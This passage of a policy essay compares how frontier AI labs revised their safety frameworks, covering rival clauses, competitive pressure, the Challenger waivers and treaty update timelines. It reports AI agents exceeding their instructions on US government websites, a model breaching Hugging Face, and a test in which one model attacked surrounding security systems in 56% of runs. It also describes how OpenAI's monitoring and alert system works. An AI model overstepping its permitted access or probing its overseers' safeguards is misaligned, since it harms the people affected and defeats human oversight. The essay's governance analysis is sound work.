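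Other parts of the April change made the threshold easier to cross. Replacing the whole research staff became one of two separate routes. The other covered the danger that AI could greatly accelerate research well before fully automating it, which METR (2026) thought Anthropic's February risk report had overlooked. Anthropic would also count a doubling that it could "observe or expect", so it no longer had to wait for the evidence.

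Doubling the rate of progress is a higher bar than it sounds, because growth compounds. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold in a year, so the effective scale of training grows ninefold. Doubling that rate means fitting two such years into one, which gives 9 × 9 = 81-fold growth.

A hypothetical example shows the effect of the July change. Suppose a chip shortage would now limit growth to threefold a year without AI's help, and AI's help raises it to ninefold. That is double the rate, because it amounts to two threefold increases in a year (3 × 3 = 9), so the models could cross the threshold under the April wording. But if Anthropic had sustained ninefold growth in the years before AI helped much, the July wording would require 81-fold growth (9 × 9).

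Anthropic considered this kind of case. It argued that the threshold is meant to catch the start of dramatic self-improvement, and that if AI only makes up for a slowdown from other causes, there may be good reason to expect a steady pace. That is reasonable as a point about speed, but the company in the example would still owe half its progress to AI systems, and a steady total would not make those systems easier to supervise.

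In July, Anthropic also began to require that a continuing trend seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration, whereas in April it was enough that it "could". This change loosened the threshold, because anything that crosses the July line would also have crossed the April one, but not the reverse.

It took effect on 8 July, a week before the assessment date for the models in Anthropic's August risk report. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company wrote in that report that its leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of less than a factor of two. METR saw the private version of the report and calculated that Anthropic's own figures implied a factor of 1.97.

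That is 1.5% below the line, and nobody can measure the pace of AI research so precisely. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. The models were so close to the threshold that the choice of baseline could easily have determined whether they crossed it.

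A council of governments would have struggled to judge this change, because the argument for it is technical and fairly good, but it raised the threshold at an awkward time. An outside reviewer could have applied both wordings to the same models and told the governments whether the results differed.

### Anthropic crosses the line

Anthropic disclosed that it had crossed the threshold in the prospectus it was preparing for a public sale of shares. Zinner compared successive versions. On 26 October, Anthropic wrote that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. On 2 November, it wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and admitted that it had once failed to notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 10 November, it wrote that it had determined that the threshold was met.

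Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, it had judged in the documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is going.

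Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. On 19 November the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had activated part of its policy, according to a Swedish summary, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, and its chair Max Tegmark criticised Anthropic for racing towards AI that can build itself. Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December, but version 3.4 was still the current policy, so the company had not redefined the threshold again after crossing it.

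Crossing the threshold commits Anthropic to ambitious security research and to an "eyes on everything" system, which logs all critical AI development and uses AI to search the logs for threats from people or models. Anthropic must also test its models' alignment systematically and publish the findings, subject to outside review.

According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic had already completed one item on the list, an automated system for finding jailbreaks, on 6 October, almost three months early. It had compared the system with the results of its public bounty programme. Other goals look harder. In its roadmap, Anthropic questioned whether isolated computer networks, another security idea, would be feasible within one or two years.

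None of these commitments requires a pause. Under the old policy, crossing a comparable line without adequate safeguards would have required one. Anthropic removed that promise less than nine months before it might have mattered.

The episode also somewhat supports Karnofsky's view that people report danger more honestly when the report does not shut down their work. Anthropic could have waited, because it did not think its newest released model had crossed the threshold, but it acted on a forecast, as the words "or expect" allowed. Zinner points out that a company that acts only on benchmark results will always be late, because the research behind those results has already happened. However, the declaration was easier to make because it had so few consequences for Anthropic.

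Outsiders can't check the forecast. METR had unusually good access for a wider study, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic wanted to avoid helping other developers speed up, which is a safety reason as well as a commercial one. The public version still persuaded some people. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays METR's estimate that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate (range 1.3 to 3 times) and quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as thinking that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold.

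A multinational lab might never issue a prospectus, so its founders would need to require it to tell members promptly when it crosses a threshold or expects to cross one, and to show the members' experts the unredacted forecast.

### Why the timing doesn't settle the matter

People usually discover that a rule is badly written when they try to apply it, so honest and self-serving changes tend to happen at the same time. Anthropic's timing alone therefore doesn't prove bad faith.

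The direction of the changes is better evidence. If Anthropic had revised its rules only because it was learning, it should have found some of them too weak as models approached them. Yet it mostly loosened the rules that were about to bind, as it did with the testing interval, the level 4 tests, the insider footnote, the affirmative case and the July baseline. When it tightened the policy, it mostly changed reports and reviews or added thresholds. The words "or expect" are the main exception.

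This isn't conclusive either. The people who wrote the first policy in 2023 had little evidence and may have leaned towards strict rules, in which case revisions based on what Anthropic later learned would loosen more rules than they tightened.

Some changes also loosen a rule in one respect and tighten it in another. Until May 2026, a model crossed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons if it could significantly help, for example, a moderately resourced team with expert support to make a weapon far worse than COVID-19. Since then, the model has had to be able to replace one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists, but the weapon need only be comparable to COVID-19. The threshold therefore no longer covers a model that gives experts a great deal of help with an extreme weapon but can't replace the specialist. It now covers a model that could replace the specialist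 for a weapon about as deadly as COVID-19. Anthropic may have been right to think that scarce expertise is the real barrier.

Eight revisions at one company can't show how often developers in general loosen their rules, and they provide no evidence of how governments would have voted. Anthropic also had commercial rivals throughout, so its record can't separate the effect of amending its own rules from that of competition. The record does show that a company known for its caution will remove a burdensome promise before it binds, and that no outsider had the power to stop it.

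### Restraint that no rule required

Anthropic has also chosen to restrain itself. In April 2026, it let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the choice of reviewers, and promised the Trust regular briefings. No threshold required these changes, and the approval power matters because a company that picks its own reviewers can pick friendly ones. In July, Anthropic loosened its commitments slightly. It had been sharing fully unredacted risk reports with all staff who had regular clearance, but now promised only that at least 200 employees would receive them, because some of the information had become too sensitive to share so widely.

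On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The company wanted the time to improve security and alignment, and Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. Smaller-scale research continued. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up.

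Amodei called these steps voluntary and unilateral. Anthropic had already added a sentence to the policy in April confirming that it could pause whenever it thought fit. Eight months later it held back a model while its competitors were free to continue. Its critics had feared it would never do this once the promise was gone. This is good evidence that a lab's leaders can be more cautious than their rules require.

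The delay is modest, though. It could last six weeks, whereas Karnofsky had feared that the old policy might require a pause of years. Amodei still considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, though he writes that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely. He hopes to formalise the new steps over time, and proposes legislation that would include limits on how fast AI can improve itself. Until something like that is in place, Anthropic can resume training when it chooses, without any outsider having to agree that its security is good enough.

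The director of a multinational lab could order a similar delay even if governments controlled every change to the safety policy. But the director could remove a promise to pause alone only if the founders had let the leadership loosen the rules.

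## Does competition drive the loosening, and would a multinational lab escape it?

Anthropic gave competition as its main reason for dropping the promise to pause. If competition makes developers weaken their safety policies, a multinational lab with no rivals might keep its promises with much less supervision, and its member governments could leave more of the policy to its leadership. This argument assumes that competition explains the loosening and that the joint lab would face neither competition nor anything else with the same effect, and both assumptions seem at most partly true.

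### How developers write rivals into their policies

A rival clause lets a developer lower its safeguards because a competitor has weaker ones. Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, had one in a footnote about extreme emergencies. The company said it could imagine loosening its restrictions if a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, was scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and if AI would help prevent the catastrophe. It would do this only in consultation with governments, and would make its case publicly as far as it could.

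The October 2024 version was much broader, and an ordinary competitor could now trigger a clause that Anthropic had first written with rogue states in mind. The clause applied if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic might then lower its own required safeguards, on the grounds that it would be adding little to the danger. It promised to acknowledge the overall risk and, in place of the earlier duty to consult governments, to press the US government to regulate.

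Until 2026, Anthropic made strong promises with an exception in case rivals had weak safeguards. In an appendix to its current policy, it makes strong promises only for cases in which rivals are far behind or are also careful. If Anthropic is about to have a model that crosses its threshold for automated research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make the same argument and it needs time to catch up with their safety. If a single competitor adopts a much better safeguard at a cost Anthropic could match, Anthropic will try to match the safeguard but won't necessarily delay development.

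In the appendix, Anthropic makes no firm promise for what seems the most likely situation, in which several developers are close together and at least one is careless. It says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing. After OpenAI released Astra in September 2026, Anthropic would have found it hard to show that no competitor was close, and the other promise to delay no longer applies if even one competitor is careless.

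OpenAI's rival clause, added in April 2025, applies if another frontier developer builds or releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists four conditions OpenAI must meet before weakening its own requirements in response. The company must rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. In the framework itself, OpenAI also promises to share information supporting the claim that its safeguards remain more protective.

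These conditions are fairly demanding as written, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them. OpenAI also says its leadership can act without the Safety Advisory Group, which has no power to "filibuster". Anthropic is stricter, since its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve a risk report that relies heavily on rivals' actions.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) treats other developers' models as one factor in deciding whether a risk is acceptable, rather than addressing them in a separate clause. The company reasons that if a similar public model has few safeguards, releasing its own probably adds little risk. It may also accept security below its recommended level if that security matches what others apply to similar models. So Google DeepMind only has to match its rivals, whereas OpenAI promises to do better than them. Google DeepMind also does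 not promise to announce when it relies on these comparisons.

Google DeepMind considers other public models when it judges safeguards against misuse, but not when it judges deployment safeguards for misalignment and automated research. This distinction seems right. A terrorist who can't get help from one model may turn to another, but a rival's poorly safeguarded model doesn't make a company's own model less likely to sabotage its research. OpenAI doesn't make this distinction, and its clause covers all its tracked categories, including AI that improves itself.

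The thresholds in Meta's April 2026 *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* have no explicit rival clause, but the word "uniquely" could have a similar effect. A model can reach Meta's critical level if releasing it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack and Meta can't reduce the risk. If a competitor's model already enables the same attack, Meta could argue that its own no longer does so uniquely. That would probably lower the model only to the high level, where Meta must still reduce the risk before release. Meta also gives an example of a fixed standard that doesn't depend on competitors. On a test of questions about biological weapons, the model must refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time under a typical set of attacks, which is a low figure but one that anyone can check.

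| Policy | What could excuse weaker safeguards | What limits the change |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | A reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe | Consultation with governments and, where possible, a public case |
| Anthropic, 2024 | A developer at or near a threshold without equivalent safeguards | Acknowledging the overall risk and lobbying for regulation |
| Anthropic, 2026 | A close competitor that can't show its models are safe | Board and Trust approval if the case relies heavily on rivals |
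| OpenAI, 2025 | A rival's High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | Four conditions, which OpenAI applies itself |
| Google DeepMind, 2026 | Similar models with weaker protection | For deployment safeguards, misuse only |
| Meta, 2026 | No explicit clause, but possibly a rival model that enables the same attack | Affects only one route to the critical level |

Except for Meta's use of "uniquely", these provisions do not change the capability thresholds. OpenAI measures a model's help to novices against the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind uses a baseline without generative AI. A model can therefore count as dangerous even when similar models are widely available, and rivals matter only when the company decides how to respond to the danger. A multinational lab would do well to copy this. If it measured danger against the models already on the market, its thresholds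 would rise without any vote every time an outsider recklessly released a more dangerous model.

### The argument for watching the competition

Anthropic justifies its appendix by arguing that the danger to the world depends on every developer, so one company's restraint may achieve little. A careful company that stops while others continue also loses the ability to do safety research at the frontier. This is a collective action problem, because the developers might all prefer that everyone stop, but each does worse by stopping alone. Google DeepMind applies the same reasoning to security. It recommends very strong protection for models that can fully automate its research teams' work, but adds that the whole field must adopt it.

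A rival's carelessness makes a company's own safeguards less valuable only to the extent that the two models are substitutes. Suppose, for illustration, that a competitor's unprotected model creates a 10% chance of a disaster this year. If everyone who might misuse a second unprotected model would otherwise have used the first, releasing the second adds no risk. But if the second model creates an independent 10% chance, because it reaches different people or fails in different ways, the total rises to 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19%. With five such models it is about 41%. Companies that rely on the marginal-risk argument tend to assume nearly perfect substitution, and they have an interest in doing so.

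The argument also treats everyone else's behaviour as fixed. Three developers could each truthfully say that pausing alone would change little because the other two would continue, but each would then be part of the reason the others gave for continuing.

This is why critics think rival clauses make every policy depend on the weakest one. If three developers had strong, moderate and poor safeguards, OpenAI's wording could let the first two weaken theirs until they were only slightly better than the third's. The condition about overall risk should prevent the worst of this, but a company could apply it to one small step at a time, and each step would look harmless next to the existing risk. The weakest developer may not have a policy at all. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twenty companies that have agreed since May 2024 to publish one, but lists only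 twelve that had done so by December 2025.

When OpenAI published its clause, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute told Fortune that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) also quotes Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the company, who thought the clause showed that competitive pressure, not safety, governs OpenAI's decisions.

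The forum review *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* is more favourable to the clause, even though it describes OpenAI as very untrustworthy on safety. The reviewer doubts that OpenAI would stay more protective than its rival, but thinks a public promise to do so, with evidence, is better than no promise. The clause might also make it easier for the company to admit that its safeguards are inadequate. This is reasonable, since a company without such a clause can still lower its safeguards under pressure and would have more reason to hide it. The reviewer expects OpenAI's leadership to do whatever it wants in any case.

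The companies say that the real solution lies with governments. Anthropic thinks its recommendations would work best if third parties decided which developers must argue for the safety of their models and whether the arguments are good enough. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for labs to act collectively and for governments to help them coordinate. A multinational lab would be one way for its members to coordinate, because developers that have merged can't undercut each other.

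### What else OpenAI changed in April 2025

Competition does not seem to be the whole explanation for the loosening. Only one of the twelve key changes OpenAI listed in its 2025 framework concerns what rivals release.

The change that drew the most attention was the removal of persuasion, the risk that a model could manipulate people on a large scale, for example to swing an election. OpenAI had tested models for this before release. It now said that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and often needed society-level solutions. It would instead rely on usage rules, including limits on political campaigning, and on investigations of misuse.

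Experts disagreed about the removal. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that fights AI-manipulated media, told Goldman and Kahn that it was a mistake given how persuasive language models were becoming. An AI safety researcher outside OpenAI, who asked not to be named, found it reasonable because persuasion is hard to test before release and much less clear-cut than help with a weapon. The forum reviewer also thought it was right, but still had some worry about models that deceive.

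OpenAI later brought persuasion back in another form. Its Frontier Governance Framework, which addresses its legal duties, has a risk tier for harmful manipulation. Google DeepMind also has a threshold for harmful manipulation, though it calls the threshold exploratory. The competitive pressure on OpenAI had hardly eased in the meantime, so it more likely added the tier because of the law. This suggests that an outside rule can restore a protection that a company has dropped, whatever its rivals are doing.

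OpenAI also moved nuclear and radiological risks, along with a model's ability to copy itself and survive, to a category for further research, and it stopped prioritizing safety drills. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, complained that the new framework no longer required tests of fine-tuned models, which have had extra training for a particular purpose such as misuse. OpenAI had promised in the old framework that independent third parties would audit the test results, but the new one provides for outside evaluation only where OpenAI thinks a model warrants it. OpenAI's change log omits these last two changes, and thezvi warned in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the log was incomplete.

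According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the company had never kept either promise, so the new text was "weaker but more honest". A council of governments asked to approve such a change would first want to know why OpenAI hadn't kept the old promises, but nothing in OpenAI's own list of changes would have prompted the question.

Other parts of the revision were improvements. OpenAI had previously judged its safeguards by rerunning its capability tests on the protected model. A model that refuses direct questions can easily pass such a test and still be jailbroken. OpenAI therefore dropped the method, which it called flawed, and began to assess each safeguard separately. It also added protections against misaligned models inside the company, a danger the old framework had covered in a single sentence.

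Competition may still have shaped the revision in ways that OpenAI did not mention. The company wrote that it was releasing better models more often than ever and needed automated tests that could keep up. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* notes that the framework followed reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews. A competing company may loosen its rules because it has less time to follow them, even if it does not cite a rival.

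### Tightening under the same pressure

Google DeepMind and Meta, which compete in the same market, both revised their policies in April 2026, but with different results. Google DeepMind added "tracked capability levels", which catch less severe risks at lower levels of ability than its main thresholds do. It also defined a new security level aimed at insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. The review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* found that the update was an improvement overall, but that the new governance section was thin and the company's external accountability was limited.

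Meta's revision was more mixed. Meta wrote in an earlier version, the *Frontier AI Framework*, that if a model reached the critical threshold and the company could not reduce the risk, "we will stop development". The 2026 version drops those words from the equivalent sentence. In its table of thresholds, Meta now promises to continue development only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", which is vaguer. Elsewhere, however, it says it will continue only once safeguards have reduced the risk to moderate or lower. If it follows the stricter passage, little has changed. Meta also now commits to publishing a risk report for each frontier release.

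Developers have also slowed down to their own disadvantage, so competition evidently doesn't always prevent it. OpenAI voluntarily paused some of its training in the summer of 2026 and acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research". Anthropic's delay in November was also voluntary.

This comparison can't show how much competition matters, because every company in it has rivals and nobody can observe what each would have done without them. Competition is a believable reason for Anthropic to have dropped its promise to pause, the commitment that would have put it at the greatest disadvantage if others had carried on. But Anthropic did so before any competitor had forced the choice on it. Competition is a weaker explanation for smaller changes, such as Anthropic's longer testing interval, and the staff of a multinational lab would tire of a badly designed testing schedule just as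 much.

### The rivals a treaty would not reach

A multinational lab might have no competitors among its members, since Forethought's draft treaty would bar them from training frontier models elsewhere without permission. But the treaty would not bind countries that had not signed it, and China, for example, is not among the proposed founders.

A multinational lab's lead over outsiders may be short. Sebastian Raschka estimated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best open-weight model trailed the best closed ones by about three months in December 2026. Anybody can download an open-weight model, so users can remove its safeguards and its developer can't take it back. If a multinational lab held back a dangerous model for longer than three months, a model of similar general ability might already be circulating without safeguards. The lab's director could then make the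 same case for weaker safeguards that companies make today.

Raschka's figure is only a rough guide to the lead a joint lab would have. It rests on benchmark scores, which measure general ability rather than how much a model would help an attacker, and it leaves out unreleased models. Pooling the members' chips and researchers could lengthen the lead, and slow decisions among governments could shorten it. Still, a short lead limits how long a lab can wait. Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks would use up nearly half of a three-month lead, and a safeguard that took four months to build would take longer than the lead itself.

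A lead of several years would be very different. Under its policy, Anthropic would then have to hold back its most capable models until it could argue strongly that they were safe, for as long as it believed it had a significant lead. The founders of a joint lab could reasonably ask for at least that much caution. The director could not object that caution would let a less careful developer take the lead, because no other developer would be close.

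Since the founders can't know how long the lead will last, they would have to decide in advance who may declare that it has ended. This looks like a good candidate for a reserved decision. A rival clause depends on what foreign developers can do and how well they protect their models, and governments with intelligence services may know more about this than the lab does. Deciding to match a rival state's risks is also a matter of foreign policy. The founders could adopt OpenAI's four conditions, let the members' council judge whether the lab has met them, and add a date, which OpenAI left out, when the old safeguards return unless the council votes again. They could also follow Google DeepMind and exclude deployment safeguards against misalignment.

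### Deadlines without a market

Even a lab with no serious rival would have budgets, ministers and launch dates, and these can weaken a safety rule. The *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) describes how NASA managers repeatedly waived a restriction they had imposed themselves.

The shuttle's two booster rockets came in segments, and rubber O-rings sealed the joints against hot gas. Engineers had found erosion on some of the rings since the early flights. On a flight in April 1985, the main ring in one joint failed to seal and the gas also damaged the backup ring. That July, Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, imposed a launch constraint, a formal finding that a problem is serious enough to justify not flying. He then waived it for six flights in a row. The senior officials who made the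 final decision to launch Challenger did not know about the constraint or the waivers. On the cold morning of 28 January 1986, a booster joint leaked and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

Mulloy and others believed that the joints had enough margin to keep the crew safe, and each safe return seemed to support them. The commission concluded that NASA and Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had accepted a growing risk apparently because they had got away with it the last time. An AI lab could easily reason the same way. If it releases five models with an exemption from some safeguard and nothing terrible happens, the sixth exemption will feel routine, even though the sixth model is more capable than the others.

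NASA was trying to build up to 24 flights a year and had promised launch dates to customers. It competed with Europe's Ariane rocket for some of those customers, so rivalry may have added to the pressure. But the commission traced much of the pressure to the country's reliance on the shuttle as its main way of reaching space. The commission did not show that the schedule caused each particular waiver.

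This counts against the idea that a joint lab could be trusted because it had no rivals. Members that had given up their own frontier training would depend on the lab for their best AI, including the AI their armed forces and companies needed. Each delay would affect all of them at once, and they would have no other supplier. A treaty that removed competition could therefore increase the pressure to deliver. ITER also has no commercial rivals, and its regulator still had to stop it from welding misshapen sections together.

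The shuttle case suggests limits on a director's discretion. Mulloy could impose and lift the constraint, and he was also responsible for having the boosters ready. In a multinational lab, the person who answers for the release date should not be able to waive a required safeguard alone. Any waiver should cover a single model, and the member governments and outside reviewers should hear of it before the release. A second waiver of the same rule should need the governments' approval, because it in effect amends the policy. Under such a rule, Mulloy would have had to take the joint problem to someone above him in August 1985, five months before the accident.

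That person might have waived the constraint too. Governments would set many of a joint lab's deadlines, and a minister who had promised voters a new model by the autumn might be no stricter than the director. This is a reason to send waivers to reviewers who have made no such promises, as well as to the council. The founders could safely give the director much more freedom to miss a deadline by stating in the lab's funding agreement that a delay for safety can't lead to the loss of the lab's budget or the director's dismissal.

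## Can governments decide as fast as the science changes?

If governments have to approve changes to a multinational lab's safety policy, the lab will sometimes have to wait for them. OpenAI's experience with Astra gives some idea of how long a lab can wait. Several treaties contain technical lists and rules that need regular updating, and their history shows how long governments have taken to make those updates.

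### Astra by date

OpenAI had very little warning. Based on a few days of tests in early August 2026 and the views of experts, it concluded on the night of August 6 that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. It published this conclusion the next day, along with its first restrictions. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, and it began to monitor the model for risky actions wherever it worked as an agent, including in training.

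The US government heard about the delay but does not seem to have had a formal say in it. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying the company had "voluntarily informed" the administration of its plans.

On 18 August, OpenAI described a wider slowdown. It was holding back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. Many other Astra jobs were waiting until staff could move them to more secure systems. The two-week training pause had followed the break-in at Hugging Face. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, dates the pause to July, so it probably began before anyone had the Astra results. On 18 August, OpenAI also announced the rewrite of its Preparedness Framework.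 Axios noted that most of the existing framework dated from 2023.

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September it classed Astra as Critical, the first of its models to reach that level, and judged the safeguards good enough for release. It released the model two days later, but at first only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work.

The next emergency came three weeks later, on 25 September, when OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on several US government websites during the summer. Within hours, the company halted training of its latest models. According to Condon, it said it would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to pause again as AI develops.

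### What OpenAI had to invent

Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI had to halt work on a Critical model until it had specified the safeguards. It also had to reduce the model's risk sufficiently during development, even if it did not plan a release.

OpenAI slowed its work on Astra but does not seem to have stopped all of it. The company could argue that its rule required a halt only once it had formally classed the model as Critical. It did that on 1 September, in the same post in which it declared the safeguards sufficient, so on this reading the rule required no pause. A multinational lab could avoid this by starting the halt as soon as it can't rule out a dangerous capability, instead of when it confirms one. For Astra, the halt would then have begun on 7 August.

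The framework named broad types of safeguard, such as monitoring and limits on what a model can reach. In August, OpenAI had to decide what these meant for a model as capable as Astra. It required stronger isolation for any job that ran model-written code. It also redesigned its networks so that breaking into one job would not by itself give a model access to the internet.

The new monitoring system illustrates how much detail was missing. Classifiers check the model's internal activity at every token, the small unit of text that a model reads or writes. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the system finding something. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary and staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are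 expected to pause the work.

None of this was running on the model that broke into Hugging Face. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, attributes the gap to a bad forecast. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do.

OpenAI's 20% estimate for monitoring applies only to the monitored inference compute, which is the computing power used to run the models. If the monitored work used 30% of a lab's computing power, for example, monitoring would use another 6% (0.3 × 0.2). This is still a large unplanned expense, and a director who needed a budget vote to cover it might start monitoring months late. The founders of a joint lab would be wise to give management a reserve for urgent safeguards.

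OpenAI also built a new test from the incident. It gave models very hard hacking tasks and deliberately left the surrounding security systems exposed, to see whether a model would attack them instead of doing the task. OpenAI reported on 1 September that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, attacked those systems in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. A lab that had to wait for nine governments to approve this test could not have used it on Astra in time.

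### The unfinished rewrite

OpenAI does not appear to have published the rewritten framework by early December 2026. On 28 September, it published initial guidelines for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. It argued that some documentation of this kind should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, but had not yet codified the practice.

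OpenAI's list of safety news from 7 October to 9 November includes a revised Model Spec, the document on how its models should behave, but no new Preparedness Framework. On 18 November, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which covers safeguards from research to release. Its *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, proposed a starting point for safety standards that developers could share.

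OpenAI put new safeguards in place for Astra in less than four weeks, but more than fifteen weeks after announcing the rewrite of its framework, it had not presented a new one, even though it did not have to persuade any government. Writing general rules for future models is slow even inside one company, so governments deserve some allowance for taking time over it.

This comparison may be too favorable to governments. OpenAI could leave the document unfinished because its leadership could act without it. A multinational lab that needed an approved policy before it could resume training would be under far more pressure to finish.

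Astra is also only one case, and a lab might have more time in other areas, such as biological weapons, where Anthropic spent months unable to show whether the risk was high or low. But the general complaint is common. The UK's AI Security Institute, which has tested frontier models for three years, warned in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that progress had outpaced several practices for managing risk. It was especially concerned about risks that now appear during development, before any release. An outside body has even less time to act on these risks, because the danger may begin before the lab has a finished model to show anyone.

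### Four ways to update a treaty

**The Montreal Protocol** is a 1987 treaty to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its members can tighten the schedule for a chemical the treaty already controls by making an "adjustment", which no parliament has to ratify. A government must propose an adjustment at least six months before the meeting that will decide on it. If the members can't reach consensus, they can adopt it with two thirds of those voting, including a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. The adjustment normally takes effect six months after the UN notifies the members, and it binds every country that has accepted controls on that chemical, including any that voted against it.

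In March 2007, several countries proposed a faster phase-out of HCFCs, a group of chemicals used mainly in refrigeration and foam. The members agreed in September, and the change took effect in May 2008, about 14 months after the proposals. It brought the phase-out in developing countries forward from 2040 to 2030, apart from a small allowance for servicing old equipment.

**The Chemical Weapons Convention** has three lists, called schedules, of chemicals that its members must declare and open to inspection. When a member proposes a change to the schedules, the Executive Council, a group of 41 member states, has 90 days to make a recommendation. If the council recommends adopting the change, the change passes unless a member objects within another 90 days. If one does, the annual conference of all the members decides, by a two-thirds vote if it can't reach consensus. An approved change takes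 effect 180 days after the members receive notice of the approval.

The members first used this procedure to add chemicals after attackers in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok nerve agent that was not on the schedules in March 2018. The US, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of these agents that October. The council backed the proposal in January 2019, but Russia wanted to add its own list, and after an objection the question went to the full conference. In November 2019 the conference agreed by consensus to add the three countries' chemicals and a revised version of Russia's list. The new schedules took effect in June 2020, about 20 months after the first proposal.

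SOLAS, the international convention on safety at sea, counts governments as accepting a technical amendment unless they object. Members of the International Maritime Organization (IMO) that belong to the convention can adopt such an amendment by a two-thirds majority of those voting. Governments then have at least a year to object. The amendment fails if more than a third of the member governments object, or if the objectors' merchant fleets make up at least half of the world's tonnage. Otherwise, it takes effect six months after the objection period ends for every member that did not object.

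After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the IMO's assembly called for a review of security at sea. A conference adopted new security rules for ships and ports in December 2002, and they came into force on 1 July 2004. The process took about 31 months from the assembly's request, even though governments considered the subject urgent.

**The Rotterdam Convention**, which covers trade in hazardous chemicals and pesticides, has been much slower. When a chemical is on its main list, exporting countries must respect each importing country's decision on whether to accept it, but the listing does not ban the chemical. A committee of government-appointed experts reviews each candidate. The member countries can then add it only by consensus, and they cannot vote if they fail to reach one.

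Chrysotile, or white asbestos, causes cancer, and the experts have found that it meets the criteria for listing. The members first considered listing it at their October 2006 conference and were still deadlocked at their spring 2025 conference, more than 18 years later. Russia and Kazakhstan, which mine chrysotile, have been among the countries blocking the listing. Canada, once a major exporter, blocked it in 2011 and dropped its opposition in 2012, but other countries kept blocking it. In 2023, a group of members that included Switzerland and Australia proposed a new list to which members could add chemicals by a three-quarters vote when consensus failed, but the conference did not adopt the proposal.

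### The two sets of durations

| Case | Clock starts | Time to a decision | Time until it took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's first restrictions on Astra | Critical capability not ruled out, 6 August 2026 | Less than a day | Some at once |
| OpenAI's finding that Astra was Critical and safe to release | First public warning, 7 August 2026 | 25 days | 27 days |
| OpenAI's rewritten framework | Announcement, 18 August 2026 | More than 15 weeks, apparently unfinished | Not yet |
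| Montreal Protocol, faster HCFC phase-out | Proposals, March 2007 | 6 months | 14 months |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, new nerve agents | First proposal, October 2018 | 13 months | 20 months |
| SOLAS, ship and port security | IMO assembly's request, November 2001 | 13 months | 31 months |
| Rotterdam Convention, chrysotile asbestos | First regular conference to consider it, October 2006 | None in more than 18 years | Not yet |

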